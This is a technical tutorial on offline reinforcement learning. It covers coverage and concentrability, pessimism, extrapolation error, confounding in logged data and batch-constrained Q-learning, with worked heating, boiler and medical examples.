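# Learning policies safely without live exploration: offline reinforcement learning, batch-constrained methods and transfer from simulation

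## Learning to act without trial and error on the real system

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program isn't given the right answers but learns by trying actions, observing the rewards that follow and adjusting. This is fine in a board game, where losing a round does no harm. It is riskier when the trial is a drug dose, a steering command or a valve setting on a running plant, because a bad trial does its damage before the program has learned from it. Researchers have therefore studied extensively how well a program can learn without live trials, by using records of past operation, a model fitted to those records, or a simulator. Learning from fixed records alone is called offline reinforcement learning or, in older papers, batch reinforcement learning.

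### The decision problem

A house's heating controller might read the temperature once an hour and then either run the heater or leave it off. Researchers write a task like this as a Markov decision process. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines one by six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the probability of each starting state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

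For simplicity, the room is either warm or cold. Each hour of heating adds −1 to the reward, and each hour in a cold room adds −3 for discomfort. If the heater runs, the room is warm in the next hour; otherwise it is cold. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode with the discount applied: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The Q-value of an action in a state, under some policy, is the expected return of taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. Q-values obey the Bellman equation, which ties each of them to the Q-values one step later:

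Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the policy picks there, and E is the average over what might happen.

Under the policy "always heat", a warm room gives a reward of −1 every hour forever, so its value is −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. A cold room gives −4 in the first hour and is warm after that, so its value is −4 + 0.9 × (−10) = −13. If the controller switches the heater off for one hour in a warm room and then returns to the policy, the reward for that hour is 0 but the room becomes cold. The Q-value of switching off is therefore 0 + 0.9 × (−13) = −11.7, which is worse than the −10 from leaving the heater on. Q-values are useful mainly because they include such delayed penalties when evaluating the current action.

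To find the best policy, one replaces the average over a′ with the maximum over all actions and applies the equation repeatedly. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) state in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that after k passes the largest error in the Q-values is at most γᵏ times its initial value. With γ at 0.9, 22 passes reduce it to less than a tenth. But this calculation, called dynamic programming, requires the transition probabilities and the rewards. Reinforcement learning is for cases where nobody can write these down, and it estimates values from sampled transitions only (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*).

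Real controllers rarely observe the whole state. A doctor knows a patient's symptoms and test results but not their full condition, and Levine and colleagues think a partially observed version of the decision process may suit medicine better. The same definitions apply, with the history of observations replacing the state.

### What exploration buys and what it costs

Exploration means taking actions other than the one that currently looks best, to learn about them. The simplest method is to pick a random action a small fraction of the time and the best-looking one otherwise.

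Exploration finds better actions and also corrects wrong estimates. Suppose the heating program has a Q-value of −5 for switching off in a warm room, where the true value is −11.7, and this error makes switching off look like the best action. A program that runs the real heater will therefore switch it off, get a cold room, and correct the estimate within one evening. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) describes the general process: when a live learner overestimates an unfamiliar action, its policy collects data on that action, and the data corrects the estimate. Optimism can help, since it leads the learner to try new things. With a fixed dataset, the estimate is never corrected. The −5 stays in the table, and the Bellman equation spreads the error to the values of every state that leads there. Such errors in the values of actions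 that are rare or absent in the data are called extrapolation error.

The obstacles to live exploration vary by field. In medicine, it is nearly ruled out. Levine and colleagues observe that clinicians would hesitate to treat patients with even a fully trained policy, and that using a partly trained one is out of the question. Exploration is also dangerous in driving. In robotics, they acknowledge in the same tutorial that live learning may be quite feasible for a single skill, but a kitchen robot would need far more practice, because it would have to cook each dish often enough to cope with all the kitchens it might encounter. In an industrial plant, a trial setting can spoil a production run or trigger a shutdown, and a slow process may need hours to settle before operators can see what the change did.

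### Limited and adversarial feedback

Without live trials, a policy must be learned entirely from recorded feedback. In *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005) treat a log of this feedback as a set of records, each containing a state, the action taken, the reward, and the next state.

Feedback is limited when the records are accurate but do not contain enough information. There may be few records, and each one gives the outcome of only the chosen action. If a house's owner always runs the heater in winter, the log contains nothing about what happens when it stays off, however many winters it covers. Rewards may also be sparse, as when the only outcome that matters is whether the patient survived, and credit for it has to be divided among dozens of treatment decisions. Competent operators also leave few examples of failure. This was an early problem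 for ALVINN, a neural network of the late 1980s that learned to drive a van from human driving. Human drivers rarely stray from the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no examples of how to return to it.

Feedback is adversarial when something has altered the rewards or the transitions. The cause may be an error, such as a drifting sensor or a meter that logs zero consumption every night, or it may be an opponent who changes records to influence what the program learns (data poisoning). Both cause much the same problem for the learner, because the altered records have the same format as accurate ones. From the broken meter's log, a sound algorithm will learn that heating at night uses no energy. More data is the standard remedy for limited feedback, but here more data of the same kind will only reinforce the error. An opponent is worse than a fault in one respect, because he can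 choose to alter the records where a change does the most harm.

### Four substitutes for live exploration

| Substitute | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the log | States and actions; no rewards | Whoever produced the log acted well |
| Offline reinforcement learning | States, actions, rewards and next states | The log has good coverage of what a better policy would do |
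| A model learned from the log | The same records | The model stays accurate wherever the new policy goes |
| A hand-built simulator | Enough knowledge of the system to program it | The reality gap, its difference from the real system, is small |

**Imitation.** Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, is ordinary supervised learning with the state as input and the operator's action as the label. It is the easiest of the four methods to try and often the right place to start. But it copies the operator's faults, so a policy cloned faithfully from a wasteful householder will be just as wasteful.

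A less obvious limit of behavioral cloning is that small mistakes compound. Levine and colleagues give a bound, taken from earlier work by Ross and others, on the expected number of mistakes over a task of H steps when the clone errs on a fraction ε of the states in the log. Up to a constant, the bound is H²ε, and no better one is possible in general. At each step, the clone has a chance of about ε of taking a wrong action that leads somewhere the log does not cover. From then on the error rate ε no longer applies, and the clone may keep making mistakes for all the remaining steps. Over 100 steps with an error rate of 1%, H²ε is 100, so the bound does not rule out a mistake at every step. This analysis assumes that every action in the log was the right one.

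A known remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), reduces the bound to Hε, which is one mistake in the same example. It runs the learned policy, collects the states the policy reaches, and has the expert choose an action for each. This requires running an unfinished policy on the real system, so DAgger can't be used in the cases considered here.

**Offline reinforcement learning.** Because it uses the rewards, an offline learner can in principle do better than the people whose actions were logged, for example by combining parts of different attempts. Levine and colleagues imagine a robot that has cooked one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers, and that then makes an onion and carrot soup without new practice. Fujimoto and colleagues also stress that the approach places no formal restriction on the quality of the data. But offline learning is harder than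 imitation. To improve on the log, the learner has to estimate what would have happened under actions that the operators did not take, and standard machine learning methods have accuracy guarantees only for data like their training data.

The records may also omit some of the reasons for a decision. If a doctor gave a strong drug to patients who looked ill in some way that the file does not mention, the drug will appear to cause bad outcomes. Rawat points out that "off-policy" means only that the policy under study differs from the one that produced the data. A causal reading requires further assumptions, including that the recorded history contains whatever influenced both the choice and the result.

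In an earlier paper, Ernst and colleagues describe how to learn a model from logged data and plan with it. One fits two functions to the records, one for the probability of each next state and one for the expected reward, then runs dynamic programming as though the fitted functions were correct. With only a few states, one can estimate the probabilities by counting how often each next state followed a given state and action. Chi and colleagues consider it a notable advantage that a learned model can be used for new tasks without going back to the data. If the electricity tariff changes, for example, one can change the reward function and plan again. However, the model is still limited by what the log contains, so its prediction for an action nobody took is a guess.

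One option is a **hand-built simulator**, in which engineers write down the physics or the rules of the process and the program explores freely. In theory, this is the most favorable setting for learning, because the learner can try any action in any state any number of times. Rawat calls researchers' usual situation "simulator omnipotence": they can easily produce millions of trajectories, so they are limited by computing time rather than the amount of data. He also says that reliance on accurate simulators still limits the successes of reinforcement learning. Levine and colleagues see the popularity of simulators as a sign of how weak offline methods were in 2020. They argue that many people would not bother to build a simulator by hand if they could simply train on recorded data. That seems fair for tasks with plentiful logs, but less so for a machine that has not yet run and therefore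 has none.

### Off-policy is not the same as offline

Off-policy learning is easily confused with learning from a fixed log. An on-policy method improves a policy with data from that same policy. An off-policy method can also use data from a different policy, called the behaviour policy, and many descriptions of Q-learning imply that any existing log will do. In practice, most off-policy programs keep collecting data as they train. They store their experience in a buffer, train on a sample of it, act with the improved policy, and add the new experience to the buffer. The data is somewhat out of date, but it comes from recent versions of the policy being trained, and new experience still corrects bad estimates after a short delay.

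Fully offline learning removes the data collection step. In a generic Q-learning program, this only requires filling the buffer with the logged data and setting the number of new steps to zero. The program will still run, but it may not learn anything useful.

Learning in rounds lies between the two. *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) studies the case in which a fixed policy collects a batch of data, and the learner may then update the policy before the next round. Each policy runs on the real system, so none can perform badly, and exploration must be tightly controlled. Many practical deployments work this way, since few organisations train a policy once and never update it.

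### From regression trees to deep networks

Learning from a fixed log predates the deep networks that made it popular. Most later work builds on fitted Q-iteration, which Ernst and colleagues first named in a 2005 paper but had already described in earlier work. The method turns the Bellman equation into a series of standard regression problems. It starts with a Q-function that is zero everywhere. For each record in the log, it computes a target equal to the observed reward plus γ times the highest current Q-value in the next state. It then fits a regression from states and actions to these targets, uses the result as the new Q-function, and repeats the process.

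Each pass includes rewards from one step further into the future. In the heating example, the first pass learns only immediate rewards, so in a warm room "off" (0) scores higher than "heat" (−1). The second pass includes the next hour, which is cold if the heating is off, so "off" falls to 0.9 × (−3) = −2.7 and now scores lower than "heat", which stays at −1.

Ernst and colleagues fitted the Q-functions with ensembles of regression trees. Choosing the trees' splits entirely at random guaranteed that the sequence of Q-functions would converge. Less random trees carried no such guarantee but were consistently more accurate, a trade-off that recurs throughout this field. Ernst and colleagues also bound the loss from stopping after N passes by 2γᴺB/(1 − γ)², where B is the largest possible absolute reward. For the heating task, B is 4, and 64 passes bring the bound below 1. The bound covers only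 the loss from looking a finite number of steps ahead with exact Q-functions. It omits regression error, which a sparse log increases.

The paper made no assumption about how the records were produced. Experiments of that period often used easier data than the theory allowed for, as many of the early methods learned from logs of uniformly random actions. Such logs include a bit of everything, but no hospital or factory will ever produce one. Several methods also went back to the system for more data between rounds. In their 2012 chapter on batch reinforcement learning, Lange, Gabel and Riedmiller distinguished "pure" batch learning, which never returns to the system, from "growing" batch learning, which does.

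Deep networks then took over, and for some years nearly all of the successful programs kept collecting new data as they learned. Fujimoto and colleagues showed how much this mattered. In one of their tests, they trained two copies of a standard deep learner on an identical stream of data from a simulated hopping robot. The copy that controlled the robot learned well, while the other, which only received the data, did far worse in every trial. Their paper also proposed restricting the policy to actions resembling those in the log, and the modern literature begins with it. By 2020 that literature was large enough for a tutorial by Levine and colleagues, who preferred the word "offline" because "batch" already had another meaning in machine learning. The subject is now a standard one. Chi and colleagues give it a section alongside online learning and learning with a simulator, and Rawat's survey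 of March 2026 does much the same for economists.

### Where the risk goes

The four substitutes don't remove the risk of a bad policy, but they change when and how its failures become visible. A live learner makes its mistakes during training, where its poor returns can be seen. An offline learner makes no visible mistakes until it is deployed, and training may give no warning of them. Rawat notes that these algorithms can settle on an inferior policy "without diagnostic indication". A simulator produces many visible failures during training, but only of the kinds its builders thought to include.

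The careful work therefore has to happen before the policy first runs on the real system. Developers start by checking whether the log can support a better policy than the one that produced it, and whether any records are corrupted. It makes sense to choose a method only after these checks. The options include a cautious form of Q-learning, a model fitted to the log, or a simulator that has passed a comparison with real measurements. Developers then estimate the new policy's return from data that another policy produced, which is difficult and sometimes can't be done with any precision. If the estimate is good enough, they introduce the policy in stages, with a person or an older controller ready to take over, because the policy has not yet been tested on the real system.

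## Checking whether the logged data can support a better policy

The first task, before any training, is to audit the log. Whatever the algorithm, a learner can improve on the operators only if the log includes some actions better than their usual ones, along with the results. The audit involves counting what the log contains and finding out how the records were produced, which can't be determined from counts alone.

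### Support and concentrability

The support of a log is the set of state-action pairs that the behaviour policy produces with nonzero probability. If a candidate policy takes an action outside the support, the log contains no evidence about the result. Passing this yes-or-no test means little, though, because an action that operators take once in ten years is still in the support.

The concentrability coefficient measures how well the log covers a policy. Let d(s, a) be the share of its time that the policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted by γ as in the return. Let μ(s, a) be the share of that pair in the data. The coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

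C = max over all (s, a) of d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

The concentrability coefficient equals 1 if the data matches the policy exactly, and it is infinite if the policy visits state-action pairs that have zero probability under the data distribution. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two versions. All-policy concentrability is the highest coefficient of any policy. Single-policy concentrability, written C*, is the coefficient of one target policy, usually the best one.

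The two can be far apart. Suppose the log of the heated house has 1,000 hourly records:

| | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Warm room | 905 | 45 |
| Cold room | 45 | 5 |

Starting from a warm room, the best policy ("always heat") spends all its time with the room warm and the heater on. That pair makes up 90.5% of the log, so C* is 1/0.905, or about 1.1. The policy "never heat" spends 90% of its discounted time in a cold room with the heater off, a pair that makes up only 0.5% of the log, so its ratio is 0.9/0.005, or 180. No policy has a higher ratio, so the all-policy coefficient is 180. The log is therefore poor by that measure, though nearly perfect by C*.

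Most guarantees before about 2020 required good coverage of all policies. Real logs rarely have it.

### Why pessimism needs coverage of only one policy

To find the best policy, a learner also needs data about bad ones, because it compares estimates, and a bad action with few records can have the highest estimate by luck. Rashidinejad and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step problem in which the best action always gives a reward of 1/2, while every other action gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. If the log has 980 records of the best action and one record each of 20 others, the chance that at least one of those 20 gave a reward on its single trial is 1 − 0.75²⁰, which is over 99%. That action then has an average reward of 1 in the log, so a learner that picks the highest average will choose it and get only 1/4 per step on average, even though the best action makes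 up 98% of the log.

Pessimism means subtracting a penalty from each average, and the penalty shrinks as the number of records n grows. In their one-step method it is

b = √( ln(2A/δ) / 2n )

where A is the number of actions and δ sets the accepted chance of error. With 21 actions and δ at 0.05, the penalty is 1.84 for an action tried once and 0.06 for an action tried 980 times. The lucky action scores 1 − 1.84 = −0.84, the best action scores 0.44, and the learner chooses correctly.

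If no average is off by more than its penalty, the learner loses at most 2b, where b is the penalty of the best action. The chosen action is worth at least its penalised score, which is at least as high as the best action's because the learner picks the highest score. The best action's penalised score is at most 2b below its true reward, with one b for the error in the average and another for the penalty itself. The bound therefore no longer depends on the counts of the other actions.

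Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved the same for tasks with many steps. They split a learned policy's shortfall into parts. One part, which they call spurious correlation, comes from errors along the learned policy's path. It is large because those errors partly determined which actions the learner chose. Another part, the intrinsic uncertainty, comes from errors along the best policy's path. Suitable penalties remove the spurious correlation, and the remaining shortfall is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. They also showed that no method can do much better on problems with a certain linear structure.

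This leads to an estimate of how much data one needs. For S states and rewards between 0 and 1, the number of records required to come within ε of the best return is, leaving out constants and logarithms,

N ≈ S · C* / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

Chi and colleagues give this bound and a lower bound of the same size, so no algorithm can improve on it in general. The original analysis by Rashidinejad and colleagues had a fifth power where this bound has a third. With 1,000 states, γ at 0.9, C* at 2 and an allowed loss of 0.5 out of a maximum return of 10, the formula gives 8 million records. With C* at 180, it gives 720 million. Halving the allowed loss quadruples the number of records required.

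An auditor can't compute C* from the log alone, because it depends on the best policy, which is still unknown. The pessimistic algorithm doesn't need C* as an input. The auditor can only check how well the data covers a specific candidate policy, such as a treatment guideline or the best operator's habits. This check is still useful because the guarantee also holds for targets other than the best policy. If the log covers a decent policy but not the best one, a pessimistic learner should do about as well as the decent one.

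The audit will sometimes show that plain imitation is the better choice. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that in the one-step problem, if the best action makes up more than half of the records, copying the most frequent action has an error that falls exponentially with the number of records. The guaranteed bound on the pessimistic method's error falls only with the square root of that number. But if the best action makes up less than half of the records, copying can fail completely.

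### A ten-step example

Suppose a plant starts its boiler in ten stages. At each stage the operator chooses between two valve settings and is right half the time. A wrong setting trips the boiler and ends the start-up. Reaching the final state, with the boiler running, takes ten right choices in a row, which happens with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or once in 1,024 start-ups. The best policy reaches that state every time, so the ratio of its visits per start-up to the operator's is 1,024. At one attempt a day, the plant would wait nearly three years, on average, to log one complete start-up.

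Now suppose a wrong setting wastes some fuel but the start-up still goes on to the next stage. Every start-up then passes through all ten stages, and half the records at each stage show the right setting, so the ratio is 2. After 100 start-ups, the log has about 50 records of the right setting at every stage, although the chance that even one start-up got all ten right is only 9%. The learner can do without a perfect example because it can combine a good third stage from one start-up with a good fourth stage from another.

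The operator has the same habits in both plants. The quality of the data depends as much on whether the system allows recovery from mistakes as on who operated it.

### What no algorithm can do

The unforgiving boiler is an instance of a general result. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that learning from logs collected by a policy fixed in advance can take a number of episodes that grows exponentially. With A actions, S states and episodes of H steps, a learner needs on the order of A^min(S−1, H)/ε² episodes in the worst case, even if the fixed policy is the best possible one for collecting data. For the boiler, the numerator is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

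Live learning avoids the exponential growth in the data required. Chi and colleagues report a method that needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes. At ten stages this gives no advantage, because H³ alone is already 1,000. At thirty stages, the passive formula gives about 1.1 billion and the live formula about 1.7 million, both before dividing by ε² and ignoring constants. However, the passive bound describes the hardest systems of a given size, which don't include the forgiving boiler.

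Counting visits to each state doesn't work in large problems, where almost every state is new. Programs instead describe each state-action pair by d numbers, called features, and may estimate its Q-value as a weighted sum of them. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) assumes that the Q-values of every policy are exactly linear in the features and that the data covers all directions in the feature space as evenly as possible. These conditions would be plenty for ordinary regression, but here, in the worst case, an algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples merely to estimate the value of a given policy, where H is the number of steps. With 20 features and 10 steps, this is 10 billion samples. So many are needed because the estimate for each step becomes part of the target for the step before it, so errors can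 multiply all the way back to the start. The systems in the proof have only two actions and a number of states proportional to d × H, so covering the features is evidently a much weaker condition than covering the states and actions.

Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that even data covering every policy would not be enough if the only other assumption was realizability, meaning that the set of functions the learner can choose from contains the correct Q-function. Foster (not the one cited earlier), Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021). In their construction, the all-policy coefficient is at most 16 and the learner has only two candidate functions, which between them include the Q-function of every policy. The learner still needs a number of samples that grows with the cube root of the number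 of states. A picture of 64 black or white pixels has 2⁶⁴ possible states, and the cube root of that number is about 2.6 million.

The difficulty in this proof comes from over-coverage. The data includes states that no policy can reach, and these create misleading correlations with the states that matter. A real log contains only states that somebody reached, so a second theorem covers data collected by running actual policies. The data requirement still grows either with the number of states or exponentially in the concentrability coefficient or the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

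This is consistent with the sample-size bound for pessimism, which already grows with S. Fitting a function is meant to avoid that growth, but this requires a stronger assumption. The usual assumption is Bellman completeness, which means that applying a Bellman update to any function in the learner's set gives a function that is also in the set. Adding a single function to the set can break this assumption. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) adds that a richer set of functions may violate it more severely, so a bigger network is not a reliable fix.

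These are worst-case results for systems designed to be hard, and many real tasks are probably easier. But the results rule out a general guarantee that good coverage and a flexible enough network will be sufficient.

### Unrecorded causes

All the positive results above assume that, given the recorded state and action, the recorded reward and next state follow the same probabilities as in the real system. Jin and colleagues call this assumption compliance, and it can't be checked by counting. They allow the operators to choose actions in almost any way, but compliance fails under confounding, when the operators acted on something that the log omits and that also affects the outcome.

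The doctor in the earlier example gives a strong drug mainly to patients who look ill. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical files but half of them look ill.

| | Strong drug | Standard treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who look ill | 280 of 400 survive (70%) | 60 of 100 survive (60%) |
| Patients who look well | 95 of 100 survive (95%) | 360 of 400 survive (90%) |
| All patients | 375 of 500 survive (75%) | 420 of 500 survive (84%) |

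The drug helps both groups, but the log contains only the bottom row, where the drug appears to lower survival by nine points. A learner trained on this log will stop using the drug and predict that 84% of patients will survive, but only 75% will. Under the doctor's decisions 79.5% survived, so the learned policy is worse than the one it replaced.

The log would pass any test of coverage because each treatment appears 500 times. With a hundred times as many patients, the averages of 75% and 84% would only become more precise. The penalties would shrink, and a pessimistic learner would reach the same wrong answer with less estimated uncertainty. Estimating the new policy's value from the same log would repeat the error.

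The remedy is to collect different data. Staff can start recording the information that doctors were reacting to. Where doctors consider two treatments equally suitable, a hospital can choose between them at random, so that the choice doesn't depend on the patient's hidden condition. The safest logs in this respect come from an automatic controller whose inputs are all recorded, because nothing unrecorded can have influenced its choices.

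### Checks to run before training

**Action counts.** The simplest check is to count how often each action occurs in each state, grouping similar states where the measurements are continuous. The penalty formula gives a rough idea of how many records are enough. With two actions, δ at 0.05 and rewards between 0 and 1, an action needs about 220 records in a state to bring its penalty down to 0.1, and about 880 to bring it down to 0.05. Tasks with many steps need more. Counting episodes as well as rows also helps, because the sample-size bound assumes independent records, and 10,000 hourly rows from twelve patients are far from independent.

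If the rule behind the logged actions (the behaviour policy) is unknown, one can fit a model that predicts the action from the state. The auditor should check that when the model gives an action a 20% chance, the operators took that action about 20% of the time. The auditor can then use the model to list the states in which a candidate policy would choose an action that the operators almost never took there. If the model predicts nearly every action with near certainty, the operators were following a fixed rule, and the log is suitable for imitation but contains little evidence about alternatives. Multiplying the probabilities along an episode shows how quickly coverage runs out. The probabilities are also used to calculate importance weights when estimating a policy's value.

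This model also gives a partial test for confounding. If the identity of the doctor on duty helps to predict the treatment even after accounting for the recorded state, something outside the record affects decisions. It may be a harmless habit or a judgement about the patient, and the quickest way to find out is to ask the staff.

A log without failures doesn't show where the dangerous region begins. It is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a system that fails in 1% of episodes still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 of them without a failure. An auditor should find out whether no failures occurred or whether they are missing from the log, for instance because the recorder lost power when the machine tripped or because the sickest patients moved to another hospital. The auditor should also check records from test benches and commissioning runs, which may contain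 states that never arise in operation, as in the over-coverage proof.

**Changes over time.** Changes in the operators' habits do no harm by themselves and often improve coverage, but if the system itself changes, the old records describe a machine or patient population that no longer exists. One test is to fit a model of rewards and next states to the older half of the log and check how well it predicts the newer half. The comparison should use only states and actions that are common in both halves, or a change in habits will look like a change in the system.

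Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, studied how to use such old data when live learning will follow. Their algorithm keeps one estimate of the system from the new data alone and another from the old and new data together, and uses whichever is more reliable. The old data helps if its coverage is good enough or the change is small enough, and otherwise the algorithm performs as well as learning from scratch. However, the method needs live data and a known upper limit on the size of the change, and someone who has only a log may have neither.

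Training should wait if the hoped-for improvement depends on actions with almost no records, if the operators name an important cause missing from the log, or if the older half of the log predicts the newer half badly. More records of the same kind help only if the log already contains the right actions but too few of them. In that case, four times the data halves the error. On the unforgiving boiler, another 1,024 start-ups would add, on average, only one with all ten settings right. An operator who chose the right setting 90% of the time would complete 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of start-ups. Changing who or what collects the data is therefore usually better than collecting more of the same, for example by logging the best operators or letting staff vary their settings within limits they already consider safe. If that is impossible, the developers can still aim for a policy that the log covers, though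 it may be little better than a careful copy of what the operators already do.

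## Why ordinary Q-learning fails on fixed data, and the batch-constrained remedy

Ordinary Q-learning can produce a bad policy even from a log that passes every check in the audit. Its updates use values for every action available in the next state, including actions with few or no records in the log, whose values are prone to extrapolation error. Fujimoto and colleagues proposed restricting the learner to actions that the log supports.

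### Three causes of extrapolation error

Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the error to absent data, model bias and training mismatch. Absent data is the simplest cause. If nobody ever switched the heater off in a cold room, a neural network will still estimate the value of doing so. The estimate depends on whatever records look similar, and nothing limits how wrong it can be.

Model bias arises because the learner treats how often each next state followed in the log as its true probability, and the two can differ by chance. If a heater fails to start one time in ten and the log has only three attempts, there is a 73% chance that all three worked, in which case the learner will calculate as if the heater never fails.

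Training mismatch can arise even when the log has enough records of everything. Training minimises the average error over the log, so common situations dominate. In the heating log used for the audit, 905 of the 1,000 records show the heater on in a warm room and 5 show it off in a cold one, which gives the common pair 181 times the weight. A policy that leaves the heater off would rely on the estimates that training corrected least. Developers can reweight the records to match the new policy, but this doesn't help where there are no records.

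### How the maximum selects overestimates

Extrapolation errors don't cancel out, even when overestimates and underestimates are equally likely, because the Q-learning update takes the maximum over actions. Suppose a state has ten unlogged actions, each with a true value of 0, and the network's estimate for each is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The average error is 0, but the highest estimate is 1 unless all ten are too low, which happens once in 1,024 cases. The learner therefore almost always passes an overestimate back to the previous state.

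Without live trials, nothing corrects the overestimate, and every later pass reuses it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview, treats this as the familiar overestimation of Q-learning with the added difficulty that the selected action may lie outside the data. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from errors that accumulate in this way.

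Suppose, for example, that γ is 0.9 and an action in state A gives no immediate reward and leads to state B. In B, the logged action has a value of 1. An unlogged action has a true value of −10, but the network estimates it at 5.

| | Value passed back to A | Action taken in B | What the policy earns from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | Unlogged | 0.9 × (−10) = −9 |
| Batch-constrained update | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | Logged | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

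Ordinary Q-learning predicts a return of 4.5 and gets −9. The error also affects choices elsewhere. Suppose A has a second logged action that ends the episode with a reward of 2. Ordinary Q-learning will reject it for the supposed 4.5, even though the log contains both of A's actions. The batch-constrained learner will choose the action with the reward of 2, but if the guess of 5 had been right, it would have missed a return of 4.5.

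The error can also grow without limit. Suppose a machine stays in one state and earns 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the network's estimate for some unlogged action is always 25% higher than for the logged one, each pass computes 1 + 0.9 × 1.25 × Q, which multiplies the old estimate by 1.125 and adds 1. Starting from 0, the estimate reaches about 2,900 after 50 passes.

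### The same data, a much worse agent

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the failure on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. Its actions are continuous, so a program can't compare them one by one. The researchers used DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), a standard method for such tasks. It trains one network to estimate Q-values and another, the actor, to output an action with a high Q-value. New DDPG agents learned from three logs and acted in the simulator only when the researchers measured their returns.

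The "final buffer" log came from a DDPG agent that trained live for a million steps, with heavy random noise added to its actions to make the data as varied as possible. In the "concurrent" test mentioned earlier, a live agent and an offline agent shared one growing log. The "imitation" log held a million steps from a fully trained expert.

The offline agent did significantly worse than the agent that had produced the data in all three tests. The concurrent result was the most surprising, because both agents trained on identical data. Their networks started from different random values and so rated different actions highly, but only the live agent could try the actions it rated highly and learn from the results. On the expert log, the offline agent soon chose actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. An expert log contains hardly any bad actions,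 so it can't correct overestimates of their value. Value estimates were highly unstable even on the varied log.

DDPG did learn offline from 5,000 random steps on two much smaller tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, since random actions can cover tasks of that size.

The problem can also occur without neural networks. Fujimoto and colleagues describe how an older method, which averages over similar records, fails on a two-state task where the best policy alternates between two actions. Given one perfect record of each action, the method learns the right values for both records. But because each action appears only once, the method assigns it the same value in both states. It then repeats the higher-valued action forever, although that action earns nothing in the second state.

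Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the concurrent test on 57 Atari games and found that the passive agent generally failed there too. When they gave the passive agent the exact training targets that the active one used, it no longer overestimated relative to the active agent, but it still learned poorly in all but the easiest games. They conclude that the Bellman update amplifies the problem but is not its root cause. Their evidence suggests that the main factor is a flexible network that fits common actions well but rare ones poorly. A slight overestimate of one rare action is enough for the policy to start choosing it.

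Even a good policy can deteriorate in this way. Ostrovski and colleagues froze a trained agent, let it keep playing, and continued training an exact copy of it on the resulting data. The copy's play collapsed in all but the easiest games. In a separate test, an agent learning from another agent's data performed much closer to that agent when 10–20% of the data came from its own play, and matched it when half did. An offline learner can't collect such experience, so it needs another way to avoid actions whose values it can't estimate reliably.

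### Batch-constrained Q-learning and its guarantees

For problems small enough to store every Q-value in a table, Fujimoto and colleagues propose batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQL). It keeps the usual update,

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

where α is the learning rate, but takes the maximum only over actions a′ that the log contains in state s′.

In their analysis, ordinary Q-learning on a fixed log finds the optimal values of a substitute decision process whose transition probabilities are the frequencies in the log. If the log has no record of some action in some state, then in the substitute process that action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to the initial value the programmer put in the table. Q-learning therefore never corrects that arbitrary value.

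A policy's estimated values are free of extrapolation error for every possible reward function only if the transition frequencies in the log equal the true probabilities for every state-action pair the policy visits. In a random environment, this may take infinitely many records. In a deterministic environment, one record of each pair is enough, because the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. A policy there avoids the error for all reward functions exactly when it is batch-constrained, which, when values are stored in a table, means that the log contains every state-action pair the policy visits.

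The log must also be coherent, meaning that every next state in it is also the starting state of some record, unless the episode ended there. Complete episodes satisfy this automatically. If the environment is deterministic, the log is coherent, and the usual conditions on the learning rate and repeated sampling of the records hold, BCQL converges to the best batch-constrained policy, even when the log doesn't cover every action. From any state in the log, this policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy.

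The forgiving boiler, where a wrong valve setting wastes fuel but doesn't stop the start-up, shows how useful this can be. Suppose the boiler always responds the same way, and the log has ten start-ups by an operator who chooses the right setting half the time at each stage. The chance that at least one start-up got all ten stages right is about 1%. The chance that the log contains the right setting at least once for every stage is about 99%, and in that case BCQL will find the perfect start-up.

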